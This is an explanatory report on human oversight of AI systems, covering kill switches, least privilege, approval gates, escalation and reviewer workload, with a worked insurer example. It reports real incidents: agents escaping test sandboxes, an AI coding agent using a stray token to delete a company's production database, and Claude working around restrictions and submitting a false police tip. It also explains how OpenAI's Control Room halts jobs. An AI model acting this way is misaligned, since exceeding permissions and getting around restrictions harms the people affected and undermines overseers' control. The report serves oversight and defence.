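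Some effects of an AI system's actions cannot be undone. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the example of an email that the wrong person has already read. Other effects can be reversed only if someone prepared for them, for instance by saving a copy of a server's data before an agent could delete it.

Moving to a safe state affects the whole system. At the insurer, a safe state means new claims go to staff, unfinished ones stay open, and a person must approve every payment or refusal before it is sent. Switching everything off is not always safe. An insulin pump that stopped delivering insulin could endanger the patient, so its safe state has to continue treatment in a simpler way, such as with a dose fixed in advance.

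### Two preconditions for intervention

Gaube and colleagues name two preconditions for a successful intervention. The first, oversight capability, is the overseer's ability to act. This takes authority (including the necessary access to the software), skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with other overseers. The second, intervention feasibility, is the availability of an action that addresses the risk in the circumstances. Feasibility depends on how often people must intervene, how much effort and money that takes, how urgent the problem is, and how much harm a mistaken intervention would do.

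The remedy depends on which precondition is missing. If a night-shift technician could shut down the insurer's claims system but has no permission to do so, a written rule granting permission would solve the problem. The claims operations manager had everything needed to suspend the system after the storm, but a long suspension was barely feasible because staff could decide only 400 of the 2,000 daily claims. More authority or training for the manager would not have changed that.

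Whether individual overrides are feasible also depends on how many are needed. If a faulty price list causes 300 overpayments, a reviewer who takes 12 minutes to override each one would need 60 hours. Correcting the list and reversing the payments in bulk is quicker, but it requires someone with access to both.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish interventions that an organisation plans in advance from those that overseers work out on the spot. Stopping a system belongs in the first group, because people have little time to design a procedure while the harm continues. Sometimes even a good procedure is too slow. The draft standard has a clause headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so its drafters evidently expect such cases.

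### Why stopping takes more than a button

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes emergency shutdown systems as common in industrial safety, where they halt processes at refineries and chemical plants in hazardous conditions. The effects of an AI system in an office continue in other programs after the system is stopped, even though it may look easier to stop than a refinery.

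Suppose the claims operations manager stops the insurer's system at 2 p.m. Payments leave four hours after a decision, so those ordered since 10 a.m. are still in the payment software, which will send them unless someone holds them. Refusals decided since 6 p.m. the day before are waiting to go out in that evening's post. Other programs may also depend on the system. If the finance department's software reads its decisions every hour to estimate how much money to set aside, it could treat the lack of new decisions as a lack of new claims.

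Work that builds up during a stop can cause a second incident. In an incident reported by OpenAI, a protective mechanism had paused some scheduling operations, but the software that allocates computing capacity to models kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several of the programs that run the models out of service together. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. The insurer would run a similar risk if it released a backlog of 8,000 claims into the restarted system at once. With the error rate still at 7%, the system would get 560 wrong, perhaps before anyone had checked a sample.

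A stop can also fail. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the public internet from an isolated training environment in September 2026. Monitoring software raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got a query through, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it continued until staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert. Whoever orders a stop therefore has to confirm that the system has stopped.

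### A stop in six steps

At the insurer, the switch in the claims software could start the following sequence, with IT operations completing whatever the software cannot do itself:

1. Revoke the system's credentials, which are the passwords and tokens that let it read policies and order payments. This comes first because a system without access can do little further harm, even if halting it takes a while. It must also end sessions that are already open.
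2. Halt its jobs, including scheduled ones and automatic retries. Many servers restart a program that has stopped unexpectedly, so IT operations has to switch that off too.
3. Hold the outputs that have not yet taken effect. In the example, these are the payments ordered since 10 a.m. and the refusals waiting for the evening post.
4. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the log, the model version, the settings and the list of unfinished claims before anyone repairs or restarts anything, because a restart can erase what was in memory.
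5. Switch to the fallback. New claims go to staff, who begin with urgent ones, such as a family with a hole in the roof.
6. Restart under approval. The head of claims decides, after consulting the people named in the responsibility matrix.

Cutting off the AI system before starting the fallback suits an insurer, because a claim can usually wait an hour. With an insulin pump, the fallback would have to start first, because the patient cannot go without treatment in between. Revoking credentials can interrupt a payment, so staff should compare the log with the bank's records afterwards.

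Before approving the restart, the head of claims could have the system decide 200 of the waiting claims while staff check every result and hold the letters and payments. The board's limit is a 4% error rate, so the system would pass if it made eight errors or fewer. If its true error rate were still 7%, it would pass by chance about one time in 18. The insurer should therefore release the remaining claims in batches and check a sample from each.

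The fallback is usually the hardest part to provide. An older rule-based program that settled 1,000 simple claims a day would slow the growth of the insurer's backlog from 1,600 claims a day to 600, as long as it did not use the same faulty price list. Staff also need to be able to decide a claim from scratch, and they may forget how if they spend two years only checking a machine's decisions. The insurer could keep them in practice by having each reviewer decide a few claims a week without seeing the system's output.

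The insurer also needs the fallback in case someone else stops the system. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous AI system to be slowed or shut down. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it is still unclear who would operate such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. A company that processes its claims with an outside model could lose access to it at short notice through no fault of its own.

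Many organisations do not seem ready to override, reverse or stop an AI system. ISACA's 2026 poll found that few regularly test a shutdown process. According to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*, 39% of respondents to that poll did not know whether their organisation had documented one. In ISACA's European results, 59% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 21% believed they could do it within half an hour. Some of those who did not know may have jobs unrelated to stopping systems. But the respondents were professionals in fields such as IT audit and security, so colleagues would probably ask many of them for help in an emergency.

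### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for stopping its own research jobs, such as training, evaluation and data processing. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops training jobs. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models in training and, depending on the risk, raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running that model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps recent permissions in a temporary store.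 OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and aims for an immediate stop.

This design can stop a job without its cooperation because it withholds something the job needs to continue. It also fails closed. If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room works again. One fault could therefore halt all of OpenAI's frontier research, which is acceptable when the work can wait. The insurer could make the same choice for claims if it had a working fallback, but the maker of an insulin pump could not.

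The 35 seconds are counted from the stop order, so they exclude the time people or monitors take to notice a problem and decide to stop the agent. In the September incident, a stop ordered at the moment of acknowledgement would have ended the agent's output just under 16 minutes after its first successful query, instead of about 2 hours and 42 minutes after it. Nearly all of those 16 minutes would have passed before the order. Halting output also does not undo what an agent has already done, or cancel a command that another company's server is already running.

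### Permissions and approval gates for AI agents

An agent can do serious harm before anyone orders a stop, so an organisation has to limit in advance what the agent can do. The basic rule is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its task requires. The insurer's claims agent needs to read policies and order payments, but not to change a customer's bank details, delete records or edit the log. Least privilege also applies to anything the agent might find, such as a password an engineer left in a file on the same computer.

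Giving each agent its own identity makes it easier to stop as well as to trace. If the claims agent and the pricing agent shared an account, staff could not revoke one agent's access without stopping the other.

An approval gate, like the checkpoints in Singapore's framework, holds an irreversible action until a person confirms it. The gate belongs in the payment system or the database rather than in the agent's prompt. The confirmation should come through a channel the agent cannot use, such as the reviewer's phone. The request should state exactly what will happen, because "Delete 1.2 million customer records from the live database" is much easier to judge than "Approve step 14".

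A total spending limit can also apply to each claim. The insurer's agent split the burst-pipe payment into five parts of €4,600. A total limit of €5,000 per claim would have allowed the first part and blocked the rest, reducing the overpayment from €20,700 to €2,300.

Backups are the last resort when these limits fail. The organisation must keep them where the agent's account cannot reach them. Staff should regularly restore one and time the restoration, so the organisation knows whether its backups work before it has to rely on them.

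### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) is the founder's account, written the next day. The agent, made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the rental firms' live data and the backups, which were on the same volume.

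The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway later recovered it (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

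A stop button would not have helped, because even a system as fast as OpenAI's would have been up to 26 seconds too late. Written instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them had already failed to stop the agent.

Least privilege might have prevented the deletion. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane blames Railway for not offering narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, responding for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, such as to one project, whereas Crane wanted to limit what it could do. A token limited to the project with the live database might still have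 been able to delete that database.

An approval gate at Railway would have stopped the agent most reliably, because it would have worked whichever token the agent found. Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation, though its dashboard already let users undo the same action for 48 hours. Railway has since extended this delay to deletions by programs. With the delay, the agent could still have ordered the deletion, but PocketOS could have cancelled it that afternoon.

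PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a recent backup with a different provider, but it could not have installed a gate in another company's system. The backup would have spared the rental firms most of the weekend they lost, though it would not have saved the database.

### The cost of wrong stops

Controls that make stopping easy also make it easier to stop a system that is working normally. At the insurer, a day's stop delays 1,600 claims whether or not the fault is real. If the error rate has risen from 3% to 7%, the stop prevents about 80 extra wrong decisions, or one for every 20 claims delayed, assuming that staff and the repaired system get about 3% wrong. The stop is then worthwhile if a wrong decision does more than 20 times as much harm as a day's wait. If the manager sees only an even chance that the rise is real, that threshold doubles to 40 times.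 The harm from wrongly refusing €6,400 for a roof is probably well above this threshold, and the harm from overpaying €50 for a window is well below it.

A short hold can reduce the number of wrong stops. When the daily sample contains nine or more errors, the insurer could hold all payments and letters while staff check another 200 claims. At 12 minutes each, this would take ten people four hours, or half their working day. If the manager suspends the system only when the second sample also contains nine or more errors, wrong stops fall from about one day in seven to one in 45. However, the double check is slightly more likely to miss a real problem. At a true error rate of 7%, it would trigger a stop on 89% of days, compared with 94% for a single sample.

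The insurer could also stop only part of the system. After the storm, 35% of claims, or 700 a day, were for storm damage. If the system still got 3% of the other 1,300 wrong, 39 of the 140 daily errors came from those claims and 101 from storm claims. Sending only storm claims to staff would remove most of the errors, and the backlog would grow by 300 a day instead of 1,600. This requires software that can stop processing one type of claim while still handling the rest, and the insurer would have to ask its supplier for this feature in advance.

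## Escalation and incident handling

A reviewer who overrides a wrong refusal helps one customer, but usually cannot find out why the system refused the claim or how many other claims it wrongly refused. The reviewer therefore needs to escalate the problem, which means passing it to someone with more authority or expertise, under set conditions and time limits. Most organisations already have a process they can use for this, because their IT departments deal with faults every day.

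### Incidents and problems

In IT service management, the field that ITIL covers, an incident is an event that interrupts a service or reduces its quality. Staff typically detect an incident, record it, classify it by urgency and likely harm, assign it, resolve it and then review how they handled it. They record it before classifying it because a fault that looks trivial may be the third of its kind that week. They should assign it to a named person, not a shared mailbox.

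A problem is the underlying cause of one or more incidents. IT departments record the two separately because staff need to end an incident quickly, whereas finding its cause can take weeks. Reviewer R-031 at the invented insurer closed the incident by overriding the refusal of claim 7714. But if the system missed the broken tiles because it reads only the first three photos, the problem remains and could cause more wrong refusals. The insurer needs a second record, which stays open until somebody has dealt with the cause.

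### Knight Capital's 97 emails

The US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in one morning in 2012 after its staff overlooked a warning and then searched for a fault while the harm continued (US Securities and Exchange Commission order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). The system was conventional automated trading software, not AI.

In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on.

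From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the order software and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30, almost an hour and a half after the first email. Power Peg no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute.

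Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million, but their monitoring tool did not show the limit, raise an alert or stop any orders. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the cause while the software kept trading. One attempted repair removed the correct code from the other seven servers, which then developed the same fault.

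The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. It also found that Knight could have prevented the failure if a second technician had checked the installation or if somebody had monitored the emails. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings.

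Knight had missed an earlier chance to learn from an incident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a disaster recovery exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not examine whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. A review after an incident should also examine whether other systems could cause the same kind of error.

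### What AI changes

An AI system's harm may be visible only in aggregate, unlike Knight's losses, which appeared in its accounts within minutes. Customers rarely call a service desk about a system that seems to be working. At the insurer, each of the 28 wrong decisions a day on claims in other languages looks like an ordinary mistake. Staff therefore need to be able to open an incident record based on a statistic, without citing a particular claim.

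The fault may also be hard to reproduce, because some AI systems give different outputs for the same input. Engineers often close a record if they cannot reproduce the fault. But if a fault occurs in one run in 50, ten reruns will miss it 82% of the time, and an engineer would need about 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A logged output that shows the fault is therefore stronger evidence than a few reruns without it.

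A third difficulty is that the cause may lie with a supplier. The insurer can stop its claims system but cannot inspect the model inside it. Even AI developers depend on other organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models could reach the internet because another organisation's test environment was misconfigured.

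More warnings also give reviewers more chances to dismiss a correct one. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The insurer could require a reason for every dismissal and have a second person check some of the dismissals.

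### The insurer's escalation table

An escalation table settles in advance who hears about an incident, how quickly they must respond and what happens if they don't. The insurer's could look like this:

| Level | Trigger | Recipient | Time limit | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Serious harm is under way, such as hundreds of wrong payments or an agent exceeding its permissions | Claims operations manager, then the deputy | 15 minutes | The software suspends the system |
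| 2. High | Nine or more errors in the daily sample of 200 claims | Claims operations manager, then the deputy | 1 hour | All payments and refusals stay on hold |
| 3. Medium | A suspected pattern, such as several overrides for the same reason | Analyst in risk and compliance | 2 working days | Staff check all refusals of that kind, and the risk committee is told |
| 4. Low | One wrong decision that a reviewer corrected, or an error caught before it did harm | Claims team leader | 5 working days | The record moves to level 3 |

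The table lists job roles, so the insurer also needs an up-to-date rota with names and phone numbers. A deputy helps a lot, unless the manager and deputy are unreachable at the same time, for example because they attend the same weekly meeting with their phones off.

The default actions in the last column are meant to limit the harm when someone misses a deadline. At Knight, a rule that stopped trading once the account passed its limit would have worked even though nobody had read the emails. But a needless suspension at the insurer delays 1,600 claims a day, so the automatic stop is reserved for level 1, where the harm can grow by the minute.

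Staff should choose the level based on the harm that could follow, not the harm so far, and pick the higher level if they are unsure. The recipient can lower it later. Reviewers who get into trouble for choosing too high a level will soon start choosing levels that are too low.

### From a reviewer's suspicion to the supplier

Suppose R-031 corrects three refusals in one week on claims written in a language other than the insurer's main one. Each customer had reported a burst pipe, but the system had attributed the damage to wear. Three cases are weak evidence, but level 3 requires only a suspicion, so R-031 reports them to the analyst.

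The system gets 7% of claims in other languages wrong, compared with 2% of claims in the main language. The analyst can confirm this in ten days instead of 20 by doubling the number of claims in other languages in the daily sample. The system makes about 20 more errors a day than it would if it were equally accurate for both groups, so it makes about 200 additional wrong decisions during the ten days of checking.

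The insurer should therefore protect these customers before it has proof. As soon as the report arrives, the analyst can have staff check every refusal in another language before the letter goes out. If there are 100 a day and each takes 12 minutes, the checks take 20 hours, a quarter of the time staff have for examining claims. This extra work is heavy but temporary. Errors in payments also go uncorrected, because staff check only refusals.

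The analyst then takes both error rates, with their sample sizes, to the risk committee, which the board has appointed to decide questions of fairness. The committee decides whether the system may continue to handle these claims and whether staff must re-examine old refusals. An analyst shouldn't decide this alone, because the decision could mean paying many customers who never complained.

The supplier receives the wrongly decided claims from the sample, with personal details removed, along with the model version and settings. It discovers that the system translates each claim before assessing it and confuses "burst" with "worn" in two languages. Under the contract, the supplier has ten working days to explain the fault or offer a temporary fix. If it misses the deadline, staff continue to check the refusals at the supplier's expense. Once the supplier has corrected the translation, the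 analyst tests a new sample before closing the problem record. The analyst also tells R-031 the result, because reviewers may stop reporting problems if they never hear what happened to their reports.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident process cannot start until somebody notices the incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude:

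- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

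In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it used a form to report seeing someone who matched "the description". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the site contained no description of the perpetrator. Claude's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Lists of prohibitions often have such gaps. Requiring approval before every submission would have covered this one.

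ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to call the police. Nine days is slow for a message to one police department, but even immediate reporting would have cut only those nine days from the 81-day total.

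Anthropic considers the impact of the cases it found minimal. The police confirmed that the tip went to spam and never reached investigators. The police site's spam handling prevented the harm, rather than Anthropic's instructions or monitoring, and officials did not explain why the site treated the tip as spam.

Anthropic had detected other incidents late too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set in which Claude also had internet access, so the company did not find a January 2026 incident until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, but found no further incidents as severe. Before the summer, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the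 evaluations had run. This may be why nobody noticed the tip in July.

Anthropic made changes before and after it found the tip. By the end of August it had added a monitor to its internal security tests that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny reports that in October Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations, and will keep it off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also modifying Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. Turning off internet access is the most dependable of these measures because it works even if the monitor misses something, but it rules out tests that need the live web.

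### Deadlines for reporting to authorities

Three laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to public authorities. They apply mainly to organisations that develop AI, not those that use it.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, once the rules for high-risk systems apply, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
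| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The reporting periods in Article 73 are upper limits, because a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Fines under the RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

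None of these deadlines binds the invented insurer, because it does not develop frontier models or provide a high-risk system. Article 26 would require a hospital that uses a high-risk diagnostic tool to report a serious incident immediately to the provider, and then to the distributor and the authority. The insurer must still report a risky breach of personal data within 72 hours under the GDPR, and EU financial law requires an initial report of a major IT incident within a day. A wrongly refused claim would probably not trigger either of these duties.

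The deadlines also don't speed up detection, since they start only when the organisation learns of the incident. They would not have affected the first 72 days of the Philadelphia case. California's law would probably not have covered the false tip, because its definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. An organisation that wants its supplier to report lesser incidents has to require it in the contract.

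### Staff channels and near misses

An escalation table works only if the person receiving a report wants to know about the problem. In Poland's employment services, an adviser who reported bad classifications to the local manager might have been reporting to the person who had banned overrides. Staff therefore need a way to report problems without going through their own manager, such as direct access to risk and compliance or an anonymous channel.

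The law already requires some of this. Under the EU's whistleblowing directive, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let staff who work on safety risks report anonymously, and to give those who report monthly updates. These channels suit a reviewer who thinks managers are hiding a problem. They are far too slow for level 1, and anonymity offers little protection if only a few people could have known the facts.

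Staff should also report near misses, errors that could have caused harm but did not. A reviewer at the insurer might almost approve a payment of €23,000 for a burst pipe because the screen cut off the last digit. No customer or auditor would find out, so the insurer learns about the faulty screen only if the reviewer reports it. Near misses are usually more common than harmful incidents, and the organisation can learn from them before anyone is harmed.

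Critics object that strict reporting rules discourage disclosure, because employees who expect punishment will keep quiet about their mistakes. Companies have a similar incentive not to search their logs, since they can't report what they haven't found. Anthropic drew public criticism from the police after it published its findings, and a company that had not looked would have avoided that publicity.

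This objection is a good reason to design the rules carefully, but not to drop them. Disclosure can lead other organisations to find their own incidents. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its first three cases because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. If both companies had kept quiet, the owners of the affected systems might never have known.

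US aviation offers a way to reduce the fear of punishment. Pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The insurer could similarly promise not to discipline reviewers who report their own honest mistakes within a day, and reserve discipline for those who hide them. Regulators could treat companies leniently when they report promptly, but also require them to monitor for problems so that they could not avoid reporting by choosing not to look for any.

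## Staffing, training and workload of overseers

Alerts, holds and escalation deadlines help only if somebody has time to review the cases. The invented insurer's monitor raises 242 alerts a day, which take 48.4 hours to check at 12 minutes each. A reviewer with an eight-hour day might spend five hours on reviews and the rest on breaks, meetings, training and phone calls. The insurer therefore needs 10 reviewers at work each day, and they would be busy for 97% of their review time. If it keeps a fifth of that time free for days with more alerts, it needs 13.

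With only three reviewers, each alert would get 3.7 minutes. When R-031 checked claim 7714, R-031 took more than five minutes to reach the photo that showed the broken tiles. A reviewer with 3.7 minutes would probably have confirmed the refusal without opening that photo.

About 24 of the 200 claims in the daily random sample also trigger an alert, so reviewers need to check them only once, but the other 176 take another 35 hours. Together, the alerts and the sample need about 84 hours a day, and the insurer's staff have only 80 hours for examining claims. A shortfall like this is easy to miss if different managers introduce the two checks. To do both and keep a fifth of the time free, the insurer would need 21 reviewers.

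### Why queues grow as spare time disappears

Alerts do not arrive evenly. Reviewers cannot save the time they have left over in a quiet hour, so alerts pile up in the next busy one. For a single reviewer, if alerts arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the reviewer opens an alert:

average wait = handling time × *b* ÷ (1 − *b*)

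Here, *b* is the share of review time during which the reviewer is busy. With a handling time of 12 minutes, the waits are:

| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 99% | 19 hours 48 minutes |

Raising a reviewer's workload from 90% to 95% of capacity more than doubles the wait. Waits are shorter when a team shares one queue, because each alert goes to whoever is free first. The equivalent formula for a team gives an average wait of 33 minutes with 10 reviewers and less than a minute with 13.

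Ten reviewers would therefore be enough on a normal day. After the storm, however, the monitor raised 298 alerts, which take almost 60 hours to check. Thirteen reviewers have 65 hours, but 10 have only 50, so they would leave 48 alerts unopened on the first day and fall further behind every day after that. Some payments would then go out before anyone opened the alerts about them.

### Experiments on automation bias

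A reviewer with enough time can still accept a wrong output. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by confirming the refusal of claim 7714. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system gave no warning.

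Wrong suggestions from an AI can greatly reduce a reviewer's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions and set the error rate, so the figures may not apply to a real product in a hospital. Still, the radiologists could see each image, and they usually rated such cases correctly when they weren't given bad advice.

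Reviewers are also less likely to correct an error when it is inconvenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels if a correction took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that showing the reasons for an AI system's output sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions but wrong advice led to worse decisions than no advice.

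Evidence from daily work is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's patient assessments. The researchers could barely distinguish these physicians' notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot, so the physicians were apparently not copying its assessments. But the comparison does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

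### Whether overseers correct discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether recruiters and lenders correct a discriminatory AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). It asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had already done a task, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done it well.

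One group decided alone. A second group received advice from a "fair" AI system that did not use gender or nationality. A third received advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told the third group that relying on this system could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic system as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone had favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into discrimination against women. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

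Gaudeul and colleagues do not consider this automation bias, because the professionals often rejected the advice. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the system. The generic system's bias still affected their choices. An organisation that knows its system discriminates should fix the system, since warning the overseers may achieve very little.

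In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said it would have helped to have clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so an overseer may not challenge a biased system if the employer seems content with it.

### Approval fatigue and habituation

AI agents also add to overseers' workload by asking for permission while they work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent makes many requests, most of them harmless, so people develop approval fatigue and start to approve them without reading. People also do less of the underlying work themselves and become worse at judging it. If developers then train the agent on these careless approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries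 that are easy to approve, whether or not the plan is sound.

This position paper draws on earlier research and users' accounts rather than a new experiment, and it presents the effect on training as a possibility. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They agree that better tools would help, but point out that no interface can prevent fatigue in someone who has been approving requests for hours.

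In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and Perplexity, which both build agents, name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. The document also describes measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users more often let agents act without asking, but interrupt them more often too. These users may be paying attention to the steps that matter instead of approving each one.

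Some of the best evidence on how reviewers change over time comes from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

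Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more of their code and would have had less to comment on. An organisation monitoring its own reviewers has the same problem, because a falling override rate can mean a better system or less careful review.

### What happened to review when output doubled

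In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a target of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 code changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Comparing developers before and after they adopted AI suggests that it raised their output by about 50%, but the study cannot determine how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

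| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment about doubled.

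The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The AI reviewers may have made up for the missing human review, or that review may not have caught much. But He and colleagues caution that many defects never lead to a reversal, and that the reversal rate does not show whether the code has become harder to maintain. The company also had unusually good conditions, including unlimited budgets for AI tools. A steady reversal rate would be even less reassuring at an insurer, since customers often do not know that a refusal was wrong.

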